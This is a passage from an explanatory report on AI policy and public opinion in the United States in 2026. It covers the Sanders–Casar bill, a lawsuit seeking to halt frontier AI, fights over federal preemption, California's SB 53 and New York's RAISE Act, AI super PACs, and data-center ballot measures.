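Casar has since moved toward a narrower target. In November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This replaces a list of traits with one activity, but that activity is still hard to define. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code, so the law would have to specify how much AI help is allowed. Sanders has kept to the broader demand. In a Senate speech in early December he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency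 Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

The bill's three main parts have very different levels of support in the nearest available polls.

| Part of the bill | Nearest poll result |
|---|---|
| Outlaw superintelligence | Just under two-thirds want a pause until advanced AI is proven safe (Bryson Gillette) |
| Pause advanced AI development | 30% want companies to stop until safety can be evaluated, and 47% want them to slow down (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
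| Create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | 74% say the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll), but 63% doubt its ability to do so (Fox News) |

None of these questions described the bill. Answers to the first come closest to showing support for it, though a pause "until proven safe" is conditional, and some people who support such a pause would reject a permanent ban. The pause looks like the bill's weakest part politically, because it would affect companies immediately and most people prefer something milder when they have the option. As in the surveys on banning sentient AI, many people who don't want companies to build something are less sure that the government should forbid it.

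A bill that only required independent safety standards would have started with 86% support. Sanders and Casar can't cite that figure as support for their own bill, which goes further, but they may still have good reasons for it. If superintelligence is likely to escape human control, a popular measure that doesn't prevent it is not much use. A radical bill can also make a moderate one look reasonable.

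Public opinion probably made the bill more attractive to introduce, since most Americans already thought in February that AI was advancing too fast. The warnings from company leaders explain its introduction at least as well. They came in the same month and let two politicians on the left use the leaders' own words against the industry.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

Some opponents of frontier AI have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders'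 warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

A judge has no reason to consult the polls. California's main unfair-competition statute requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. The state's supreme court made this easier for advocacy groups in 2023, when it held that staff time spent responding to a practice can count as such a loss. The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge that training an AI model is an unfair business practice, and that a court should halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to halt.

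If they did win, an order would restrain five large competitors at once, so none could get ahead by continuing while the other four stopped. Competitors outside the case, including the Chinese companies, could still continue, so the five would have the same complaint about China that Trump raises against slowing down.

Even if the suit fails, it may discourage companies from discussing the risks of AI in public. It uses executives' warnings as evidence against them, so executives who expect more such suits have a reason to say less. Voters and legislators would then have less information about those risks.

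## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Sanders and Casar wanted Congress to restrict AI companies, but other members wanted it to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding or forbidding them with a federal rule. Several of the largest AI companies have asked for preemption because, without a federal law, states have written most of the rules the companies must follow. By early December 2026, the Senate had rejected preemption once, 99 to 1, and Congress had passed none of the later versions.

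### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Senate turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Under the last version, a state that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). Google and OpenAI supported preempting state AI rules, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the measure as the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

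The opposition came from both parties. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes a letter against the ban from a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Forty state attorneys general had sent their own letter. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, who brought the wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, said the ban would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity".

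Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, tried to save the ban by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Their compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted laws that protect children and a Tennessee law that stops AI from copying musicians' voices. But the exemptions would not have covered laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn backed out and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted on their proposal after four in the morning on July 1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, who opposed the wider bill, voted against it.

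The contest was much closer than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats and their allies opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Cruz thought the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, said it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. Once it was certain to lose, senators who had supported it gained nothing by voting for it. The lopsided count therefore suggests that senators thought a vote for the ban would look bad, but a few Republicans decided the outcome.

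### Later attempts

In late 2025, House Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used lawsuits and federal funding. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. Trump also asked advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI, along with most state rules on data centers.

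Those exceptions closely match the previous summer's opposition. Parents and children's groups had objected to losing child-safety laws, and governors care about their own agencies and land. This match is better evidence of influence than the vote, because the White House had no obvious reason of its own to give up those powers.

| Date | Proposal | State laws at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
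| May 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | Most rules specific to AI, for ten years | Senate deleted it |
| June 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise | Many of the same rules, for five years | Blackburn withdrew |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Laws the administration considers onerous | Signed, but cannot repeal a law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Discussion draft |
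| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Rules on transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk | No House vote by mid-September |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | Not passed |

In March 2026 the White House proposed letting states keep laws on fraud, consumers and children but taking away their power to regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, divided authority similarly in their draft Great American AI Act but, unlike the 2025 ban, offered federal safety rules in exchange. Under the draft, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that, according to Future of Privacy Forum's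 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the draft bill from industry, civil society and labor groups, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut it. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but wanted Congress to reject it unless the sponsors narrowed the preemption and gave federal agencies somewhat more power.

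Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four other members. The sponsors present the bill as a single national standard on catastrophic risk (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised "the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

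Supporters of preemption have thus had to offer more and more federal regulation in return for it. They may have to offer still more after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the mix of state laws will survive the election, though a federal standard could follow.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Preemption limited to AI development would mainly affect a few state laws on frontier models. The two most important are California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois's legislature passed a third, Senate Bill 315, in 2026. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and aim to prevent catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

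| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

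SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. New York's law creates a state office that large developers must fund. The heaviest duties in both laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although Trump argued in the December order that differing state laws are especially hard on start-ups.

Earlier versions of both laws were stronger. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after 165 companies and organizations registered opposition. Newsom then convened a panel of experts. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 followed the panel's advice on outside assessment by requiring annual independent audits, after a delay to let an auditing industry grow. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill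 might stand a chance* reported that legislators removed the audit requirement in September and limited the bill to the state's biggest technology companies.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* found that the bill's maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. In the last weeks, Wiener also negotiated with industry over whistleblower protections, and they agreed to restrict who qualified and what they could report. According to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*, another change let companies disclose less detailed information, partly because the industry had asked for it. Anthropic endorsed the bill days before it passed, while trade groups that represent Amazon, Google and Meta opposed it. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it "a positive step".

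New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and a ban on large developers releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the governor's office had crossed out the entire text and replaced it with a near-exact copy of SB 53. The New York Law Journal (2025) says that technology companies and others pressed Hochul to soften the bill. According to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, some of the industry groups involved had held fundraisers for her.

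Hochul got only some of the changes she wanted to New York's RAISE Act. Her first proposal would have set the fine at $1 million and the reporting deadline at 15 days, but the final law kept the 72-hour deadline and allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations. The final law dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Cooley also lists an audit requirement among the dropped provisions, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, an amendment had removed it before Hochul's negotiations.

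Both states dropped the audits, even though independent safety checks have the most consistent majority support of any AI policy in the polls. Of the provisions that were lost, the audits are the hardest to explain if these laws follow public opinion. Less than a year later, Illinois included audits in its bill, and so did Obernolte and Trahan in theirs.

### What polls say about preemption

In polls, support for preemption depends heavily on what would replace state laws. In 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption, commissioned YouGov polling in which voters opposed, by about three to one, stopping states from regulating AI. The question included no federal protection in return, which fairly describes the 2025 ban but not the FRONTIER Act.

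Preemption's supporters find more support in polls that ask who should be in charge of AI. In Balara's poll, Congress and the president together got 35% as the best overseer of AI, compared with 26% for the states. Advocates of one national standard could cite that nine-point lead, though opponents could reply that 65% didn't choose the federal government. Preemption requires both adopting a federal rule and abolishing state ones, and the small majority in Gallup's survey who wanted federal safety rules may like state laws too.

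Neither side in the Senate seems to have relied on such numbers. Blackburn said in a statement to MeriTalk that the compromise could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (*Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*). Sanders of Arkansas wrote about states' rights, and Cantwell about consumer protection. Blackburn also had local and personal reasons to side with the states. Tennessee's music industry had championed the law on copied voices, and she announced a run for governor that August.

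### Does policy follow opinion?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known test of this question. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, who stood in for economic elites, and counted how many powerful interest groups were for or against it. The table shows the estimated rise in the probability of adoption as each measure goes from its lowest to highest value.

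| | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens appear to influence policy when analyzed alone, but their effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero once the preferences of affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups are included. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans often get the policies they want, but mainly when richer people want them too.

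Critics reply that the two income groups' preferences, which had a correlation of 0.78, are too similar for the method to separate their effects. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups took the same side on about 90% of the questions. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a much smaller advantage than 0.76 against 0.03 suggests. This finding doesn't settle whether the average citizen affects policy in the other 90%, where a politician who listened only to the rich would produce the same policies.

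Governors, attorneys general, children's groups and the music industry sided with the public against the ban in 2025, so the vote was not simply a victory of the public over elites, even though some of the world's richest companies lost. The result fits Gilens and Page's finding that elites and organized interests influence policy far more than average citizens do. The opponents also had the easier task, because they only had to stop a change. Legislative inertia has protected state laws since then, but it has also blocked the federal safety rules that most people want.

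The removal of audits is a clearer test because large companies and most of the public wanted different things, and in California the companies got what they wanted. Other explanations are possible, such as Newsom's fear of driving away an industry. When he vetoed SB 1047, he said of California's lead in AI, "I don't want to lose that competitiveness". That is partly a concern about voters' jobs, but it is not a response to their views on AI safety.

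Political scientists agree more about the effect of salience, or how much an issue matters to voters. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared public opinion with law on 39 policies in all 50 states. State law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often when the issue was salient. AI as a whole has low salience, as Gold's poll showed, but children's safety does not. The 2025 ban covered both rules for chatbots that talk to teenagers and rules for frontier models, while the newer proposals separate them. If salience made public opinion influential in 2025, companies should find it easier to get SB 53 overridden than a law on children and chatbots.

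Experiments on state legislators suggest the same. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislators about AI policy. Some received a story about a person affected by AI, some received expert information, and others received a plain message about the think tank. Legislators clicked on the stories about as often as on the expert information, and on both more often than on the plain message. Clicks don't show how legislators would vote, but the result helps explain the influence of parents like Garcia. Steve Padilla, a California senator who works on chatbot safety, told Tech Policy Press, in *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, that the issue hit home after the death of a 16-year-old Californian whose parents blame ChatGPT.

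Polls can also change how legislators vote if the legislators see them. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. National AI polls don't give legislators results for their own districts.

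### Companies that draft state bills

Companies also work on state laws directly. McQue reported for NPR in September 2026 that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that would exempt some of their key products (*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*). Public alarm about children and chatbots had made some law likely in many states. Eichen and Leong counted eleven states with broadly similar chatbot laws by June 2026 (*Chatbot laws*).

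Small differences in wording determine whom such a law protects. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in several states. In Arizona's, certain duties applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a 13-year-old who used a chatbot without an account would not count. Hawaii's required that a company have "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a child, so a company could avoid its duties by not finding out. One critic called such provisions a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to them, but for different reasons, so the industry was not fully united behind this text.

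Opponents of the companies also write bills. More than 70 organizations have endorsed the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law that treats chatbots as products whose makers are responsible for injuries. As with the laws against AI personhood, legislators short of time and staff often start from a draft someone gives them. Public feeling can then lead a legislature to pass a chatbot law without determining its contents. A voter who hears that the state has "acted on chatbots" is unlikely to notice the difference between a user and an account holder.

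### Many state laws or one federal rule

A state law can coordinate companies across the country, because a frontier company is unlikely to train a separate model for each state. Sen. Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 turned safety promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law, to create "a level playing field". A company that keeps a voluntary promise has to worry that its rivals will break theirs. SB 53 requires each company to follow its published plan. But each company writes its own plan, so it can still compete by promising less. New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have set a minimum for everyone.

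The fines are too small to change much. For a company with $500 million in revenue, about the smallest the law covers, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The reporting duties may matter more. In the two-company race described earlier, a penalty of 4 with a 40% chance of discovery was too weak to make both companies careful. If mandatory reports raised the chance of discovery to 60%, the expected penalty would rise from 1.6 to 2.4, above the threshold of 2.

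Where state laws differ but don't conflict, companies can comply with all of them by following the strictest. A company that reports every serious incident to both California and New York within 72 hours, or within 24 when people are in imminent danger, meets both states' deadlines. So far the differences are modest because New York copied much of California's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says this may ease compliance. OpenAI suggested also reducing the burden by having California accept federal testing or the European Union's code of practice as proof of compliance.

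Having several legislatures also makes it harder for companies to weaken every law. If companies had an 80% chance of weakening any one bill, and outcomes in California, New York and Illinois were independent, their chance of weakening all three would be 0.8³, or about 51%. The outcomes aren't independent, because a concession in one state can spread to the next, as it did when New York Governor Kathy Hochul used California's text. But the audit requirement returned in Illinois, which could not have happened if preemption had already taken effect.

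A single federal rule would raise or lower the pressure on every American company at once. The 2025 ban would have removed many of the state penalties without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act would bring back audits, which neither California nor New York requires, for the largest developers nationwide, so someone who wants companies to be careful could reasonably prefer it to the current state laws. But preemption would also prevent states from strengthening the rules if the federal ones proved too weak. Federal law also has an advantage for coordination because Washington can negotiate matching rules with other governments, which states have little power to do. Neither state nor federal law binds a foreign developer that does no business in the United States.

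## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

Some of the companies and investors who wanted Congress to override state AI laws also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of AI super PACs spent money on the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, one supporting lighter AI regulation and the other supporting stronger regulation. Democrats won both chambers. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

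### Two networks of AI money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to oppose strict AI regulation, and Public First launched months later to counter that group. The spending figures below come from the *Leading the Future* and *Public First* pages of Citation Needed's tracker, which the technology writer Molly White builds from federal filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
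| Aim | Light regulation, with one federal framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known sources of money | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | A linked nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic staff, including chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
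| Arms | Think Big for Democrats, American Mission for Republicans | Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans |
| Spending on congressional races | $37.6 million in 50 races by early December | $23.3 million in 14 races by late October |
| Largest bet | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Transformer's *Anthropic* lists $40 million in company donations to the nonprofit Public First Action. But Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic barred the group from using the first $20 million to influence federal elections, and disclosed this only after a reporter asked.

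The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a nonprofit of this type generally has to keep election work below half of its spending. Each dollar from Anthropic that the group spends on public education therefore lets it spend almost a dollar from other donors on candidates. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC that backed Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It doesn't have to disclose its donors, and neither does Leading the Future's nonprofit.

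Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent vast sums against regulation. White told WYSU (2026) that the contest mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both explanations could be true, since a company can believe in rules that also favor it over its competitor.

### The Bores primary

The networks' most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was the kind of legislator Leading the Future wanted to keep out of Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, 42% of their total spending on primaries, based on figures in Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

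Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but the result is hard to read as a vote against regulation. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and the network supporting Bores had outspent Leading the Future.

The money may have worked better as a warning to other legislators. Leading the Future copied its model from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that used a huge fund to punish candidates who favored stricter rules. A state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that $8 million in hostile advertising might follow. Legislators will be less deterred if they conclude that the adverts made no difference, and one primary is not enough to show whether they did.

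### Why win rates mislead

Most of the candidates backed by the two networks won their primaries. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their primaries. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. It therefore won 91% of its races, but 56% of the money it had spent by late October went to Bores.

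A second problem, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, is that super PACs can raise their win rates by spending modest sums on candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed that its candidates won 86 of 93 races. White found that they won every race in which they were clear or likely favorites, but little more than half of the competitive races.

Citation Needed's *Elections* shows much the same split. It lists candidates who received money directly from AI companies and executives in races where no AI super PAC was active. The tracker uses race ratings published in October by the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster. The second row of the table sorts the 14 listed candidates with a general-election result.

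| Source of money | Favorites who won | Other candidates who won |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | 74 of 74 | 10 of 18 |
| AI companies and executives, giving directly | 11 of 11 | 0 of 3 |

Eleven of these 14 candidates (79%) won, but that is weak evidence that AI money helped them. The winners include Republican Mike Johnson and Democrat Hakeem Jeffries, who lead their parties in the House and hold very safe seats. In North Carolina's Senate race, the donors had given to both nominees, so they were certain to have backed the winner. The three losers were all Republicans, and three losses are far too few to show much about the effect of AI money in close races.

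Spending on a safe seat can earn a donor goodwill from someone who will vote on AI bills for years, but a victory there isn't evidence that voters approved of the donor.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This suggests that public opinion affected the networks' behavior, although a group that only wanted allies in Congress would have chosen safe seats anyway.

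### Data centers on the ballot

Voters had few chances to express a view on AI regulation but many on data centers, the buildings where companies train and run AI models. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans supported building them and 42% were opposed. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% opposed having one built locally (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The two polls are roughly comparable, since the 44% in the earlier poll were people who would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025).

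Politicians in both parties changed their positions before anyone voted:

- Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, endorsed an "audit" of data-center development after his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called him too sympathetic to the industry.
- Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, restricted new data centers by executive order after his Republican opponent made the same criticism.
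- Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, came out for a one-year moratorium on construction.
- New York governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the first statewide moratorium, according to Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*.

President Trump continued to defend the industry.

On election day, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. Opponents of data centers won 39 of these by the count in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and 40 by Stan's count. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had held for years (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)).

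### Is this about AI or about electricity bills?

Polls suggest that people oppose data centers mainly because of their effects on the neighborhood, rather than because of what AI might do. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Brookings, 77% of respondents worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates, and only 14% were willing to live close to one. Candidates who attacked data centers talked about power costs, land, water and the small number of jobs the centers create.

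Brookings argues that data centers are also a proxy for wider fears about AI. People who worry about losing their jobs or about machines they can't control have no obvious way to stop a company from releasing a model, but they can go to a zoning meeting, because a data center needs local permits. Some politicians also make this connection. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said officials should approve no more data centers until there are "federal-level guardrails" (OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026)). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium whose stated purpose is human safety, not cheaper power.

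In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% did not think it a good thing to build data centers rapidly. Although the question had nothing to do with where the respondent lived, the result is not clear evidence for the proxy theory. A person who cares only about bills could easily give the same answer, because new demand for power in one county can raise rates across a region.

Party differences are no more decisive. In a Politico poll reported in Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. That 20-point gap is close to the 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is developing too fast. Attitudes toward AI could explain both gaps, but so could partisan support for or opposition to a president who promotes both AI and data centers.

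A better survey would ask a random half of its respondents to suppose the company pays for all its own power and water, so nobody's bill goes up. If opposition were much lower in that half, costs would be the main reason for it. If it were about the same, people would have to be objecting to something else, such as noise, lost farmland or AI itself, and a follow-up question could identify which.

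Some people also object on moral grounds that have little to do with the technology. A family that pays more for electricity so that a distant company can train a model may reasonably think this is unfair. This objection is about who should bear the costs of AI, so the company could answer it by compensating the family, but compensation would not satisfy someone who believes that nobody should build such powerful systems at all. On present evidence, most of the opposition is about local costs, and unease about AI probably makes people less willing to accept them.

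### Did voters punish the AI industry?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Evidence for this view includes the race in South Carolina, where two Leading the Future super PACs spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator. About half came from Building the Future, a group set up late in the campaign to help candidates who favor data centers. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that the group spent money on nobody else. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Democrats had not won a Senate race in the state since 1998.

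Graham had other weaknesses. She was a political newcomer whom Trump had backed as the interim replacement for her late brother, Lindsey Graham (Michigan Public's *Sen. Darline Graham wins GOP nomination for U.S. Senate in South Carolina* (2026)), and she needed a runoff to win her party's nomination. Andrews, a pediatrician, had raised $10.8 million by the end of June, according to News From The States. Even so, Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) described Graham as heavily favored in August, so either the race changed later or forecasters had misjudged it.

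The national swing to Democrats is an obvious possible explanation for Republican losses in close races. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues*, reported that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on nearly everything except immigration. Such a swing would have defeated Republicans in close races whoever paid for their adverts, and the results fit this well. Republicans backed by Public First also lost most of the closest races, although Public First wanted the regulation that most voters say they want. Fairshake, which campaigns on cryptocurrency, lost three of its four competitive general-election races, all with Republican candidates.

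White sees the crypto losses as part of a backlash against heavy technology spending in politics. That is possible, but Fairshake's only winner in a competitive race, Nebraska senator Pete Ricketts, was also a Republican. Voters there were evidently willing to elect him with almost $13.5 million of Fairshake's support.

Most voters would also have had trouble knowing whom to punish. On the morning of the election, Curi (2026) wrote in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two networks' adverts "largely avoided" AI. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Leading the Future's Democratic arm told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while another advert in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

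The simplest explanation for why both the industry and Public First said little about AI in their adverts is that AI regulation changes few votes. A wish to hide an unpopular product could explain the industry's silence but not Public First's, since large majorities support safety standards. Public First did announce a few early adverts about AI, including one that praised Ricketts for supporting export controls on AI chips, according to The Spokesman-Review.

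CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit poll results in which over half of voters said data centers were a major factor. Reason cited a similar result from NBC, but this is probably the same finding, since the networks have traditionally shared one exit poll. In an October NBC survey, however, only 3% called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country.

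The questions measure different things. A voter can call six issues "major" but can name only one as the most important, and an interviewer who reads out "data centers" prompts the voter to think about them. Reason also points out that voters worry about data centers chiefly because of electricity prices, so some people who told NBC that the cost of living came first may have been thinking partly of data centers. Both results are about data centers, and neither shows how voters rank AI safety or regulation. In Gold's poll of registered voters, AI came last of 13 issues.

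It is also unclear whether data centers led many voters to switch candidates. CBS News found that most opponents of a local data center voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican. In an exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). The group has an interest in that result, and Democrats also led on almost every other issue.

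Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the punishment theory. Reason attributes it to Republicans also turning against data centers, which left Democrats little to distinguish themselves with. In Michigan, for example, both Senate nominees wanted to delay construction. Struggling candidates may also have been more likely to try a new issue. The local measures are much stronger evidence of what voters wanted than any of the congressional races, because they dealt only with data centers.

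### From votes to law

The new governors and members of Congress take office in January 2027, so they have not yet been able to sign or introduce bills. The governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia have committed to tougher treatment of data centers, and their first budgets and bills will show how far they keep those commitments when dealing with companies that want to build. In Congress, Casar's planned ban on AI that builds better AI follows the broader bill from September, so the idea probably did not come from the election.

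So far, the clearest effect of public opinion came before the vote. Abbott and Shapiro moved against the data center industry after opponents attacked them, within a year or so of the fall in public support. The only obvious reason for either to take on a favored industry in the middle of a campaign was that voters had turned against it. The local ballot measures are an even more direct influence on regulation, because they let voters make law without legislators.

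But these decisions limit data center construction, and they affect the race between AI companies only indirectly. A company that loses a site in one county can look for another in the next, and a moratorium in New York may send construction to other states. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive for every company that builds in the United States. This would slow careful and reckless companies alike to some extent, but it wouldn't require any of them to test a model before releasing it.

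## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over a Pentagon contract

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Voters had no say in the deal, but a campaign called QuitGPT urged ChatGPT users to cancel in protest. Many people removed the app, and OpenAI tightened the contract within days, although the boycott probably cost it little money.

### The dispute over two limits

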